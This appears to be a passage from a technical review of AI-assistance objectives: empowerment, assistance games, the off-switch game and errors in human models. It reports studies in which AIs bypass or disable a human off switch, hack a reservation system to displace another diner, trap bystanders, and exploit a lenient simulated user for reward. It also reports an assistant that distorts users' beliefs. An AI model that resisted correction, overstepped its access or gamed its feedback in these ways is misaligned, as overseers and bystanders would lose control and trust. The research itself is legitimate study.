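Critics reply that the fence makes sense only if the AI expects the child to make a mistake, and the mathematics supports them. Channel capacity is a maximum over all ways of choosing actions, so taking away an action can never raise it. A fence that only blocks the stairs therefore can't increase the child's channel capacity, however well the AI understands stairs. An AI could favour the fence if it added up empowerment over the futures it expects, but then it would have to predict how likely the child is to fall.

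The defenders partly concede this. Some string of keystrokes would give anyone with a keyboard control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so measured by channel capacity, that money is already within their reach. The suggested remedy is to count only actions that a person could realistically work out, which again requires a model of the person. Another critic imagines a box that encrypts someone's actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe, which would give that person enormous influence but no way to steer it.

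People also give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues don't want an assistant to stand in the way of a family that decides to have a child, even though the family can then travel to fewer places on holiday. Critics see the same conflict in the hovering copilot. Defenders attribute the hovering to the game's short horizon, since a pilot with limited fuel and other things to do would keep more options by landing. They accept that an AI would need to learn people's values separately to handle short-term wants, which seems a large concession because much of an assistant's daily work concerns such wants.

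Counting options can also miss harm to a person's judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for exchanges that risked distorting users' beliefs or value judgements, or leading them to act against their own values. In some, Claude endorsed stories of persecution, and in others it wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. A user with a false belief can still take all the same actions with the same results, so channel capacity would not change. Users gave the riskier conversations higher ratings, so approval wouldn't reveal the problem either.

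### Harm to bystanders

An assistant that protects one person's options can reduce someone else's. Claire Yang and colleagues at the University of Washington studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using simulated environments called Disempower-Grid. Each is a 5-by-5 grid with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander plan paths to their goal squares and get new goals when they arrive. The assistant learns to help the user, either by maximising the user's empowerment or by inferring the user's goal. The researchers count the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's empowerment over an episode is lower than it would be with an assistant that acted at random.

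They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of assistant capability. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

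The objective made no significant difference for the two weaker assistants but a large difference for the two stronger ones. Harm did not increase steadily with capability. Yang and colleagues suggest that an empowerment-maximising assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. Some assistants blocked the bystander by staying on their goal, while others left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did not help the user.

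These percentages don't estimate how often assistants would harm bystanders in real shared spaces. The layout generator is designed to start the user in a spot where boxes can trap them. The baseline is also an assistant that moves things at random, which may free a trapped bystander by accident.

The freezing result also depends on a human model. The empowerment calculation assumes that everyone moves at random after the first step, although the simulated people plan their paths. Yang and colleagues think this is why the empowerment-maximising assistant had little reason to freeze the bystander, since its calculation already allowed for random movement. If they are right, the lowest figure in the table depends on a prediction about people that is false even inside the simulation, and a more accurate human model might make the assistant more harmful.

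Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 of the 110 further layouts they used, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. The researchers weighted the two people equally and point out that there is no correct answer about whom to put first.

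## Inferring what people want and improving the human model

An assistant that only widens people's options can't tell which options matter to them now, so it may spend time unlocking a workshop that nobody wants to use. In an assistance game, the AI tries to infer what people want from what they do, and it stays uncertain while the evidence is inconclusive.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard definition of the problem of inferring what a person wants. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter, theta, that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible theta and updates these probabilities after each action the person takes. If someone makes coffee every morning, the robot learns to bring them coffee rather than to want coffee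 itself.

Because the person and the robot share a reward, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. The robot's score depends on what the person actually wants, so the robot gains nothing by merely looking helpful. Heitzig and Potham doubt that behaviour reveals people's goals. Supporters of assistance games can reply that a better human model lets the robot learn more from the same behaviour, so its help should improve as the model does.

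### Acting alone and teaching

The human model has to cover how people behave when they know a robot is watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a person who can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, after which a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to this person and a staple 0.51. Working alone, they would make two staples. If they do the same here, a robot that expects them to act as if alone learns only that they prefer staples. If it began with no idea of their preferences, it now estimates a staple's value at 0.75 on average and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to them. If they make one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on their own items, but the robot concludes that they are indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

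People who understand the robot will therefore act differently than they would alone, and a robot whose human model doesn't allow for this can leave them unable to influence what it does. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. The next block must go at the side for the shape the person wants, but it can go at the side or on top for the other. The robot assumes that the person builds as if alone, so after seeing a block placed at the side, it raises the probability it assigns to the right shape from b to at most 2b / (1 + b). A robot that starts at 25 percent reaches at most 40 percent, and it completes the wrong shape whatever the person does. Assuming a more rational person doesn't help, because the bound already assumes a perfectly rational one.

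The remedy is to model the person as a teacher. Someone who wanted the other shape would signal it more clearly by putting the block on top, so the robot can now infer the right shape from a block at the side. The paper proves that this works in one step for a certain class of games. Earlier researchers worried that such a robot would misread people who aren't trying to teach, but the paper argues that it is still more responsive to people's actions than the robot it replaces. An auditor could check directly whether people choose their blocks this way. People may also need practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated games in which the person and the assistant both have to learn good policies.

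### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same framework to study when an AI would let a person stop it. The AI is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person; it can defer, by proposing the action and letting the person allow it or switch the AI off; or it can switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

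In a simple version, the action is good (+1) with probability p and bad (−1) otherwise, and the person judges it correctly with probability q. Acting at once yields p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. If the AI defers, the person allows a good action with probability q and a bad one with probability 1 − q, which yields

pq − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − 1

Deferring therefore beats acting only if q is greater than p, meaning that the person is right more often than the AI would be by going ahead. (If p is below one half, the AI's alternative is to switch itself off, and it defers if q is greater than 1 − p.)

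Suppose p is 0.6 and q, the probability that the person is right, is 0.9. Deferring is worth 0.5 and acting is worth 0.2. An AI that believes q is 0.55 expects only 0.15 from deferring, so it bypasses the person and gets 0.3 less than it would have by deferring. If q is actually 0.55 and the AI believes it is 0.9, the AI defers and gets 0.15, which is 0.05 less than it would have gotten by acting.

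Overrating people is sometimes the worse mistake. The loss is the gap between p and the true q, so at p = 0.9 the AI loses at most 0.1 by bypassing someone, but 0.4 by deferring to someone who guesses at random. The stakes also matter. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows gains and losses of any size, and lets the person's accuracy differ between good and bad actions. By its formula, if the loss from a bad outcome is five times the gain from a good one, an AI that is 90 percent sure should defer to anyone who is right more than about 64 percent of the time. Because accuracy can differ between good and bad actions, an auditor needs separate figures for how often people block good actions and how often they let bad ones through.

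In the original version, the action can have any value U, and the AI's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean mu and standard deviation sigma. A perfectly rational person allows the action exactly when U is positive, so the AI never loses by deferring. A Boltzmann person allows it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × U)). (The paper's own beta runs the other way, with zero for perfect choice.) The advantage of deferring is then

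sigma² × (average slope of that probability) − |mu| × (probability that the person overrules the AI)

The slope measures how strongly the person's permission depends on whether the action is good. The other term is what the AI would expect to lose if the switch went off at random. When mu and sigma are both 1, the AI bypasses a person whose beta is 1 and defers to one whose beta is 3. If sigma rises to 2, it defers to both.

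Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the AI as uncertain as possible makes it less useful. The average value of the game peaks when the AI's uncertainty matches what it really doesn't know. They also don't want the AI to defer to everyone. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. In their model, the person's decision is the AI's only source of information. An AI with other sources might disable the switch, gather information itself and then decide.

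Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a stage in which the AI learns what a person likes from a set of their choices, such as between risottos with different amounts of butter. They prove that if people make mistakes, an AI will defer only if it is uncertain about what they want. Even an uncertain AI will bypass someone it considers erratic enough. In 1,000 simulated games, an AI that kept a single best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred. If being asked burdens the person at all, an AI without uncertainty won't defer even to a perfectly rational person.

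The incentive to defer is less robust in other variants. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person and the AI each see only part of the situation. This gives the AI new reasons to disable the switch, and giving the person more information can make the AI defer less. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models two AIs under one supervisor. In some regions of the model, an AI defers more as the supervisor becomes less rational. An audit of one AI and one person might miss both effects.

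### When the evidence misleads

Anca Dragan, a co-author of several of these papers, took up a harder problem after moving to Google DeepMind. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, describes an assistant told to book a table at a full restaurant. It hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's reservation. The user sees only that they have a table and gives the assistant a thumbs up. People may also reward an assistant for feeding an addiction they would rather not have.

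Dragan recommends that AI systems keep a full range of hypotheses about what people want. This guards against coincidences in the feedback, such as a user who liked an answer that happened to contain emojis. It doesn't help if the feedback is systematically biased, because the AI will still draw the wrong conclusion, and theorems on reward inference show that more data need not correct it. Dragan thinks asking a language model what people want is promising but not yet reliable. In one example, a model reversed its answer to a moral question when it was no longer asked for an explanation.

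A robot can become overconfident about what someone wants if it is wrong about what they could have done. Suppose the garden key has slipped to the back of the drawer, and the person, who can't see it, takes the workshop key. A robot that thinks they saw both keys, sets beta to 2 and starts with no idea of their goal will be 88 percent sure that they want the workshop. After three such mornings, it will be 99.8 percent sure if it assumes that the goal stays the same. The correct probability is still 50 percent, because the person could see only the workshop key each time.

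*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* sorts these errors by how the robot's list of options differs from the real one, and by whether the best option across both lists was available to the person. Simulated people demonstrated routes across small grids containing lava, and the robot inferred how much they minded lava and delay. The table compares each robot with one that had the right list, so a negative loss means the wrong list happened to help.

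| The robot's list of options | Was the best option open to the person? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves some out | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds some | Yes | −0.04 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | Yes | 0.00 |
| Adds some | No | 0.23 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so the last average reflects a few very bad cases, with losses of up to 24.7. In one such example, the person had only two poor routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list left out the worse route and added shorter routes with less lava. The person's choice was then the longest route on the list and the one with the most lava, so the robot inferred that they liked both lava and long routes.

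The study suggests giving the robot a long list, because that makes the worst case less likely. This is sensible for inferring goals, but the same list would overstate people's abilities if the robot also used it to compute human power. A designer who wants the robot to do both may need two lists. If a person does something that isn't on the list, the robot can detect that its model is wrong and fall back on a safe default.

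### People who are still finding out

People don't always know what they like. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, simulated a person choosing among four options for 50 rounds. Each option paid off with its own fixed probability, which the person could learn only by trying that option. A robot saw which option the person asked for, but not the payoffs, and decided which option they got. The table shows how much the robot changed the person's total payoff under different assumptions about them.

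| How the simulated person learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes they already know what they like |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best so far, with one random pick in ten | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might still turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
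| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Help that ignored learning was worse than no help for four of the five. Chan and colleagues prove why this can happen. If someone has bad luck the first time they try a good option, they drop it, and a robot that keeps giving them their most frequent choice ensures that they never go back to it. When a robot with the right model could choose between acting and watching, it first tried the options for the person, then watched what they chose, and finally settled on what seemed to be their favourite.

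The person who switched after every failure was a poor learner but the easiest to help, because the robot could tell from each request whether the last option had paid off. So an auditor can't assume that people who do best alone will gain most from assistance. The model of learning didn't have to be exact. A robot trained for the first kind of learner in the table also helped the next three, though the first kind gained only from a robot trained for it. All of these people were simple algorithms, so the results show that modelling learning can matter a great deal, but not which model fits real people.

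### Assistants trained on modelled people

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster method that also drops the assumption that the person is rational. The largest test so far is in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), where an assistant helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing which of more than 10^400 possible plans they are following.

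Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two pursued the goal almost optimally, one using a method that approximates the Boltzmann rule. Three imitated recordings of five people, and three combined imitation with planning. The near-optimal models predicted people's actions badly and built too fast. After ten minutes they had finished 99 or 100 percent of the house, while real people had finished 80 percent. The best imitator predicted individual actions well, but its small errors accumulated and it finished only 41 percent. One combined model predicted actions almost as well and finished 75 percent.

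The researchers used the combined model to train an assistant, which they then tested with people. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When participants removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the rest.

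This is good evidence that an assistance game with a realistic human model can produce useful help. It is weaker evidence that a better human model produces better help, because only one of the eight models was used to train the assistant that people tried. Laidlaw and colleagues tested assistants trained with the other seven only with simulated builders, where the combined models seemed to give the best results.

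For chat assistants, the human model is usually another language model playing the user. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that assistants trained with its improved simulators met the most requirements on a set of user tasks. This supports building better human models, although the evaluation used a checklist instead of real users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns that an assistant trained against a role-playing model may learn to handle only a narrow range of conversations and then fail with people.

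*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a failure of this sort. The simulated user was so cooperative that it answered vague questions, such as whether there was anything to add, by revealing the next part of its hidden goal. The assistant soon asked almost only vague questions, which earned high rewards in training but failed on tasks that called for precise ones. The researchers then trained the assistant with a stricter simulated user and kept the cooperative one for the main tests.

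*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tests its assistant on a different user model from the one the assistant plans with. An auditor could copy this precaution, which ensures that a good result can't come from a human model that is right by construction, as it was in Heitzig and Potham's gridworld. Both users are still simulations, though.

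## How far an error in the human model travels into the objective

Some errors in a human model make no difference to what an AI does, while others of the same size wreck its plans. Heitzig and Potham work out how their robot behaves when its human model is right. Their formulas can also show what happens when the model is wrong. First find the action that scores best with the parameters the robot believes, then score that action again with the true ones. The shortfall from the best score available is called regret. (The worked numbers below are new, but the power formulas are Heitzig and Potham's.)

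### Menus that are too long or too short

In the menu example, a robot decides how many options to offer a person who follows the Boltzmann rule. Suppose zeta is 2 and the robot believes beta is 4. The best menu then has 54 options. The robot expects the person to find the one they want 51 percent of the time and so to get log2 54 + 2 × log2 0.5074, or 3.80 bits.

If the person's beta is really 2, they find it only 12 percent of the time. Their power is then log2 54 + 2 × log2 0.1224, or −0.31 bits. The score can fall below zero here because the example counts only the goals on the menu, and none of them has been met yet. The table compares this error with the reverse one.

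| Believed beta | True beta | Options offered | Predicted power | Actual power | Best possible power | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 54 | 3.80 | −0.31 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 1.09 | 2.33 | 3.80 | 1.47 |

The regret is about the same in both cases, but the robot overstates its result by 4.1 bits in the first and understates it by 1.2 bits in the second. An auditor who compares predicted with actual power can therefore tell which way the human model is wrong. The size of the gap is a poor guide to the regret, since the case with the smaller gap has slightly more regret.

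The two people would probably disagree that their losses are similar. The first gets what they want 12 percent of the time with the long menu, but would get it 60 percent of the time with a shorter one. The second succeeds 92 percent of the time and misses only options the robot never showed them.

The gap between predicted and actual power also disappears when the robot does the job itself. In the keys example, a robot that believes the person's beta is 2 fetches the keys and predicts a 95 percent success rate. Its prediction is correct because the person's skill at choosing keys no longer matters. If the person's beta is really 4, they would have succeeded 98 percent of the time alone, so the robot has taken over needlessly. The error could be detected only on mornings when the robot leaves the task to the person.

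### Too few questions

In the confirmation example, errors in the two directions do very different amounts of harm. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that assumes people give the wrong order 1 percent of the time predicts a goal-attainment capability of 0.9801 if it obeys at once and 0.9796 if it asks for one confirmation, so it doesn't ask. If people actually give the wrong order 10 percent of the time, their capability is 0.89, and one confirmation would have raised it to 0.96. With two possible goals and zeta at 2, the regret is 0.23 bits.

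Suppose instead that the robot assumes an error rate of 10 percent and the true rate is 1 percent. It asks once, and the person's capability is 0.9796 instead of 0.9801. A designer who is unsure of the error rate should therefore assume a higher one, although in the menu example neither direction is safe.

The robot starts asking at an assumed error rate of about 1.05 percent. An estimate of 2 percent would still have been far too low but would have led to the right decision.

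### Errors that compound

Many goals take several steps, and a person may have to get all of them right. Suppose a goal has 20 steps and the human model predicts a 95 percent chance of success at each, when the true chance is 90 percent. The predicted chance of reaching the goal is 0.95^20, or 0.36, and the true chance is 0.90^20, or 0.12. At zeta 2, the goal's contribution to the sum inside the power formula is 8.7 times too large, an error of 3.1 bits.

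The error in the person's total power may be much smaller. The 2026 version of the objective requires at least one goal to hold at any moment, and such a goal contributes 1 to the sum. If the 20-step task is the only other goal, the person's power is 0.02 bits and the robot estimates it at 0.17 bits. Easily reached goals therefore make the score less sensitive to errors about remote goals, but they also give the robot little reason to help with long, difficult tasks.

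Suppose that, in every state, the model's probability for any set of human actions is within epsilon of the true probability. Then, even with compounding, the predicted chance of reaching a goal within H steps is off by at most H × epsilon.

To prove this, we run the modelled person and the real person side by side from the same state, with the same robot and the same random events in the world. While they are in the same state, we can match up their random choices so that they take the same action with probability at least 1 − epsilon. When they do, they move to the same next state. They stay together for all H steps with probability at least (1 − epsilon)^H, and in that case either both reach the goal or neither does. Their chances of success therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − epsilon)^H, which is at most H × epsilon.

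This is a version of the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 to bound the error in a plan's estimated value when the model is imperfect. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives a sharper bound by tracking how much the predicted and true distributions of states still overlap after each step, which gives the factor (1 − epsilon)^H. The usual lemma covers a reward at every step, so its bound grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Here a goal counts only once, so the bound grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. Errors in long-term power can grow faster because it adds up scores over time.

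In the 20-step example, epsilon is 0.05, so the simple bound is 1, which is uninformative, and the sharper one is 0.64. The actual difference was 0.24. It would have been 0.64 if the model had assumed that the person never slips and they slipped one time in twenty. A designer would need a human model accurate to about half a percentage point at every step to guarantee a prediction within ten percentage points over 20 steps. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's result as a sign that further progress has to come from how developers train models, since better analysis won't shrink the bound.

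Discounting gives less protection than one might expect. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no deadline, an error of one percentage point per step can shift a goal's capability by as much as 0.50. For example, the model might predict that someone will never press a button when they actually have a 1% chance of pressing it at each step. The true discounted chance that they eventually press it is 0.50, but the predicted chance is zero.

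Testing one action at a time can miss much of this error. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) splits the error in a simulated result into response error, which comes from mispredicting what happens in the states people are really in, and state-displacement error, which comes from the simulation drifting into different states. An auditor who checked single actions from recorded states would have rated the best imitator in Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft experiments highly, even though it fell far behind real builders.

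### Errors that cancel

A large error can be harmless if it affects every option in the same way. Call the predicted score minus the true score the overestimate. Then

regret = (overestimate of the chosen option) − (overestimate of the best option) − (predicted lead of the chosen option over the best one)

For the overlong menu, this is 4.1 − 1.2 − 1.5, or 1.4 bits. If the robot had overrated both menus by 4.1 bits, it would have picked the right one. According to a general result in Lobel and Parr's paper, if a model misjudges the value of every plan by at most some amount, the plan it ranks first falls short of the true best by at most twice that amount. The shortfall is largest when the model overrates the chosen plan and underrates the best one.

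Heitzig and Potham designed their objective so that misjudging every chance of success by the same factor does not change the robot's policy. They state this requirement in their 2025 paper, and the 2026 axioms about delay have the same effect. Suppose that all capabilities are really b times what the robot thinks, where b is below 1. The robot then overestimates each person's individual power by zeta × log2(1/b), and aggregate power by xi times that amount. The error in long-term power and in the score of every action is eta × rho times the error in aggregate power. Since every score is too high by the same amount, the differences between scores are unchanged, and the robot's choice depends only on those differences.

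Suppose a visitor interrupts one morning in ten and the assistant doesn't know it. The person's chance of success is then 0.855 instead of 0.95 if the assistant fetches the keys, and 0.79 instead of 0.88 if it doesn't. Each option loses 0.30 bits, so fetching is still ahead by 0.22 bits.

The cancellation is exact only while no goal holds yet, because a goal that already holds has a capability of 1 whatever the human model predicts. Suppose one action leaves a person with two goals attained and no others within reach, while another leaves them with one goal attained and two more that the human model predicts they can reach with probability 0.8 each. With zeta = 2, the sums are 2 and 1 + 2 × 0.8² = 2.28, so the robot chooses the second action. If the true probabilities are a fifth lower, at 0.64, the second sum is 1.82 and the first action is better. The requirement that some goal always holds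 therefore weakens the cancellation.

Errors in beta don't scale all the robot's plans equally either. A robot that takes beta to be 4 when it is 2 overstates the person's chance of success by a factor of 1.11 when the person has two options, 1.54 with six and 4.15 with 54. The factor is 1 if the robot does the job itself. Similarly, a robot that puts the person's chance of success at each step of a task at 95 percent when it is 90 overstates their chance of completing the task by a factor of 1.11 over two steps and 2.95 over twenty. A robot that overrates people's reliability will therefore tend to favour plans that require them to choose among many options or complete many steps, while one that underrates it will tend to do things itself.

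### Errors about the least powerful person

When the objective combines several people, the effect of an error also depends on whom it concerns. For example, at zeta 2, someone who finds the option they want on a menu of 16 a quarter of the time has 0 bits of power, and someone who always finds it has 4. With xi at 1, each person's marginal weight (how much a small gain in their power raises aggregate power) is proportional to 2^(−bits), so the weaker person has 1 / (1 + 1/16), or 94 percent, of the total weight.

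Suppose the robot scores the weaker person at 3 bits, as if they found the right option 71 percent of the time. Their share of the weight is then (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/16), or 67 percent. A small gain for them should count 16 times as much as the same gain for the stronger person, but it counts only twice as much. The robot would therefore give the stronger person 0.3 bits rather than give the weaker one 0.1, although by the true scores the 0.1 bits would raise aggregate power much more.

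The error also makes the situation look 2.5 bits better than it is. Overrating the stronger person by the same 3 bits would change aggregate power by less than 0.1 bits. Auditors should therefore check predictions about the least powerful people first.

Using an average beta for everyone would produce this pattern. It overrates the least reliable people, whose power the objective is meant to protect, and an audit that reported only average accuracy could miss this error.

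### Errors in objectives that infer goals

In an assistance game, an error in the human model first distorts the robot's estimate of what people want. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. For any set of recorded actions, they can construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The case is contrived, because the constructed person differs from the model only at the exact actions in the recording.

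Under a further condition, Hong and colleagues prove that

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × (average divergence between the model and the person)

The divergence measures how badly the model predicts the person's actions in the states they visit. The constant c is larger when people's choices distinguish more sharply between possible rewards. The condition is roughly that if an action becomes less attractive as some reward rises, it doesn't become attractive again when the reward rises further. The paper gives a simple navigation task where this condition fails, even though it seems natural.

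In tests on grids and in the Lunar Lander game, small errors in the human model did not lead to large reward errors, whether the researchers simulated the bias or estimated it from real people's demonstrations. This is encouraging for work on better human models, but it doesn't guarantee good decisions, because some environments magnify small differences between the inferred reward and the true one. Hong and colleagues therefore limit their theorem to errors in the inferred reward.

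*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* proves that if someone picks an option worth d less than the best one, the probability of that choice under their true goal is at most exp(−beta × d). When d is 0.5, this limit is 0.37 at beta 2 and 0.007 at beta 10, so a robot that assumes the higher beta can almost rule out the true goal after a single mistake. A robot that sets beta too low learns more slowly and hedges more. The paper recommends guessing low when setting beta.

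Experiments with people also suggest that errors in the human model affect an agent's decisions. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019) studied agents that had learned the cooking game Overcooked by playing with copies of themselves or with other agents trained alongside them. When paired with a model of human play, these agents did significantly worse than agents designed to play with that model. The pattern was weaker with real people. In a separate test, a planner that accounted for human behaviour had an advantage only when it had the exact model of its partner. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft experiments, the assistants trained with near-optimal human models did worst when paired with the other human models.

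Needless help can make a system worse for its user without lowering the success rate. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) tested a system that shares control of a robot with its operator and tries to avoid "over-helping". It had the highest success rate of all the methods, including full manual control, but participants rated manual control higher on several questions. The paper suggests that the system may not have adapted to how each person likes to move. An objective that scores only whether people reach their goals would rank the system above manual control.

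The table gives the likely harm from each direction of error. "Calculated" marks results from worked examples, as opposed to published findings.

| Type of objective | Estimate of people's ability | Likely harm | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human power | Too high | Overload from long menus, missing confirmations, help withdrawn | Calculated from the formulas of Heitzig and Potham |
| Human power | Too low | Needless takeover, too few options | Calculated; Heitzig and Potham published the button example, where the robot chooses for an unreliable person |
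| Empowerment | Too high, because the measure assumes perfect use of every option | Help withdrawn from people who make mistakes | Calculated; Heitzig and Potham published the point that the measure ignores mistakes |
| Empowerment | Too low, if an approximation treats people as moving at random | Misjudged interference with bystanders, which can make the assistant more or less harmful | Suggested in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* |
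| Inferring goals | Too high | Slips mistaken for wishes, overconfidence | Published in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* |
| Inferring goals | Too low | Slower learning, more hedging | Published in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* |
| Deferring to an off switch | Too high | People block good actions or allow bad ones | Calculated from a simple off-switch game |
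| Deferring to an off switch | Too low | Human correction ignored | Published by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Wängberg and colleagues and Benavoli and colleagues |

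## Whether behaviour can show what people want and what they are able to do

More data would reduce some of the errors described so far. Sceptics argue that others would remain however long the system observed a person, because different accounts of what the person wants and is able to do can predict exactly the same behaviour. In such cases the true account is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind could not single it out.

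### Three accounts of one person

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an AI that can already predict a person perfectly in every situation. To learn what the person wants, it has to split their behaviour into a reward, which scores what they want, and a planner, which turns any reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill and biases. The AI observes only the behaviour that the two produce together. Any reward can fit that behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs what was observed.

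Someone who picks up the garden key every morning may want the garden and choose perfectly, may want to avoid the garden and choose as badly as possible, or may want nothing in particular and follow a fixed rule, "take the garden key". Formally, let R be a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else. A planner that picks the highest-scoring action under R, one that picks the lowest-scoring action under −R, and one that repeats the observed behaviour under a reward of zero all produce the same actions in every situation.

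Further observation can't show which of these accounts is true, yet what the assistant should do depends on the answer. It should open the garden for the first person and keep the second one out, and for the third it makes no difference. Caution doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the AI does, some reward that fits the behaviour gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

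### Why the simplest account need not be the true one

A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the account in which a person always chooses the worst action, even though such a person sounds far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any account that fits must generate the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Each of the three accounts adds only a line or two to that program, such as "score 1 for whatever this program does", so all three are about as simple as an account can be. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes only a line, so the true account and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

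The true account is probably longer, because it has to specify where the person goes wrong and by how much. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. An account that treats this as a mistake has to specify how large it is in each case, and the behaviour doesn't show what the person would have paid without the bias.

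This last step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with qualitative evidence, such as the finding that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They prove the rest, but only for programming languages that can express the basic operations briefly. They need this restriction because someone could design a language in which the true account is the single character 0.

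They conclude that an AI needs what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. It can't learn these from observation alone. People seem to share many of them, since they often agree about who is being irrational. In one of the paper's examples, Alice holds a very strong poker hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls, either because she wants money and trusts the odds, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and trusts his confidence. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might see whether she was relying on the cards or on Bob's manner, but they would first have to know what each part of that reasoning stood for.

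The theorem applies to an AI that assumes nothing about the planner, but designers don't build these systems that way. The Boltzmann rule with a positive beta assumes that people take better actions more often, which excludes the person who wants to avoid the garden. Adding habits to the model, as Heitzig and Potham do, partly allows the fixed rule again, because a strong habit of taking the garden key looks the same as a strong wish to be in the garden. Designers therefore have to make some assumption, and they need to know how much harm it does if it is only roughly right.

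### When the human model is nearly right

Hong and colleagues are fairly hopeful about this, even though they proved that, with continuous actions, a person can behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still have a very different reward from the inferred one. In such a case, the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the maximum possible. In their example, actions are numbers between 0 and 1, and the robot observes only one action, at 1. The person actually prefers actions near 0 but hugely overvalues a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so small that their overall behaviour hardly differs from the model's predictions, but the observed action falls inside it, so the robot infers that they like actions near 1.

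Their positive theorem limits the average squared error in the reward to 2/c times the average divergence. It requires log-concavity, meaning that as the reward varies, the logarithm of the probability of any given action must curve downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c.

Suppose the garden is worth 1 more than the workshop to someone, and a robot using the Boltzmann rule with beta at 2 expects them to take the garden key 88 percent of the time. If they take it 85 percent of the time, the robot infers a difference of 0.87. The squared error is 0.018, just under the bound of 0.020. Here c is 0.42, if the difference can't exceed 1. If the difference could be as large as 3, c would fall to 0.01 and the bound would be about 40 times looser. With a difference of 3, the person would take the garden key 99.8 percent of the time, so their choices would be very weak evidence of how much they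 want the garden.

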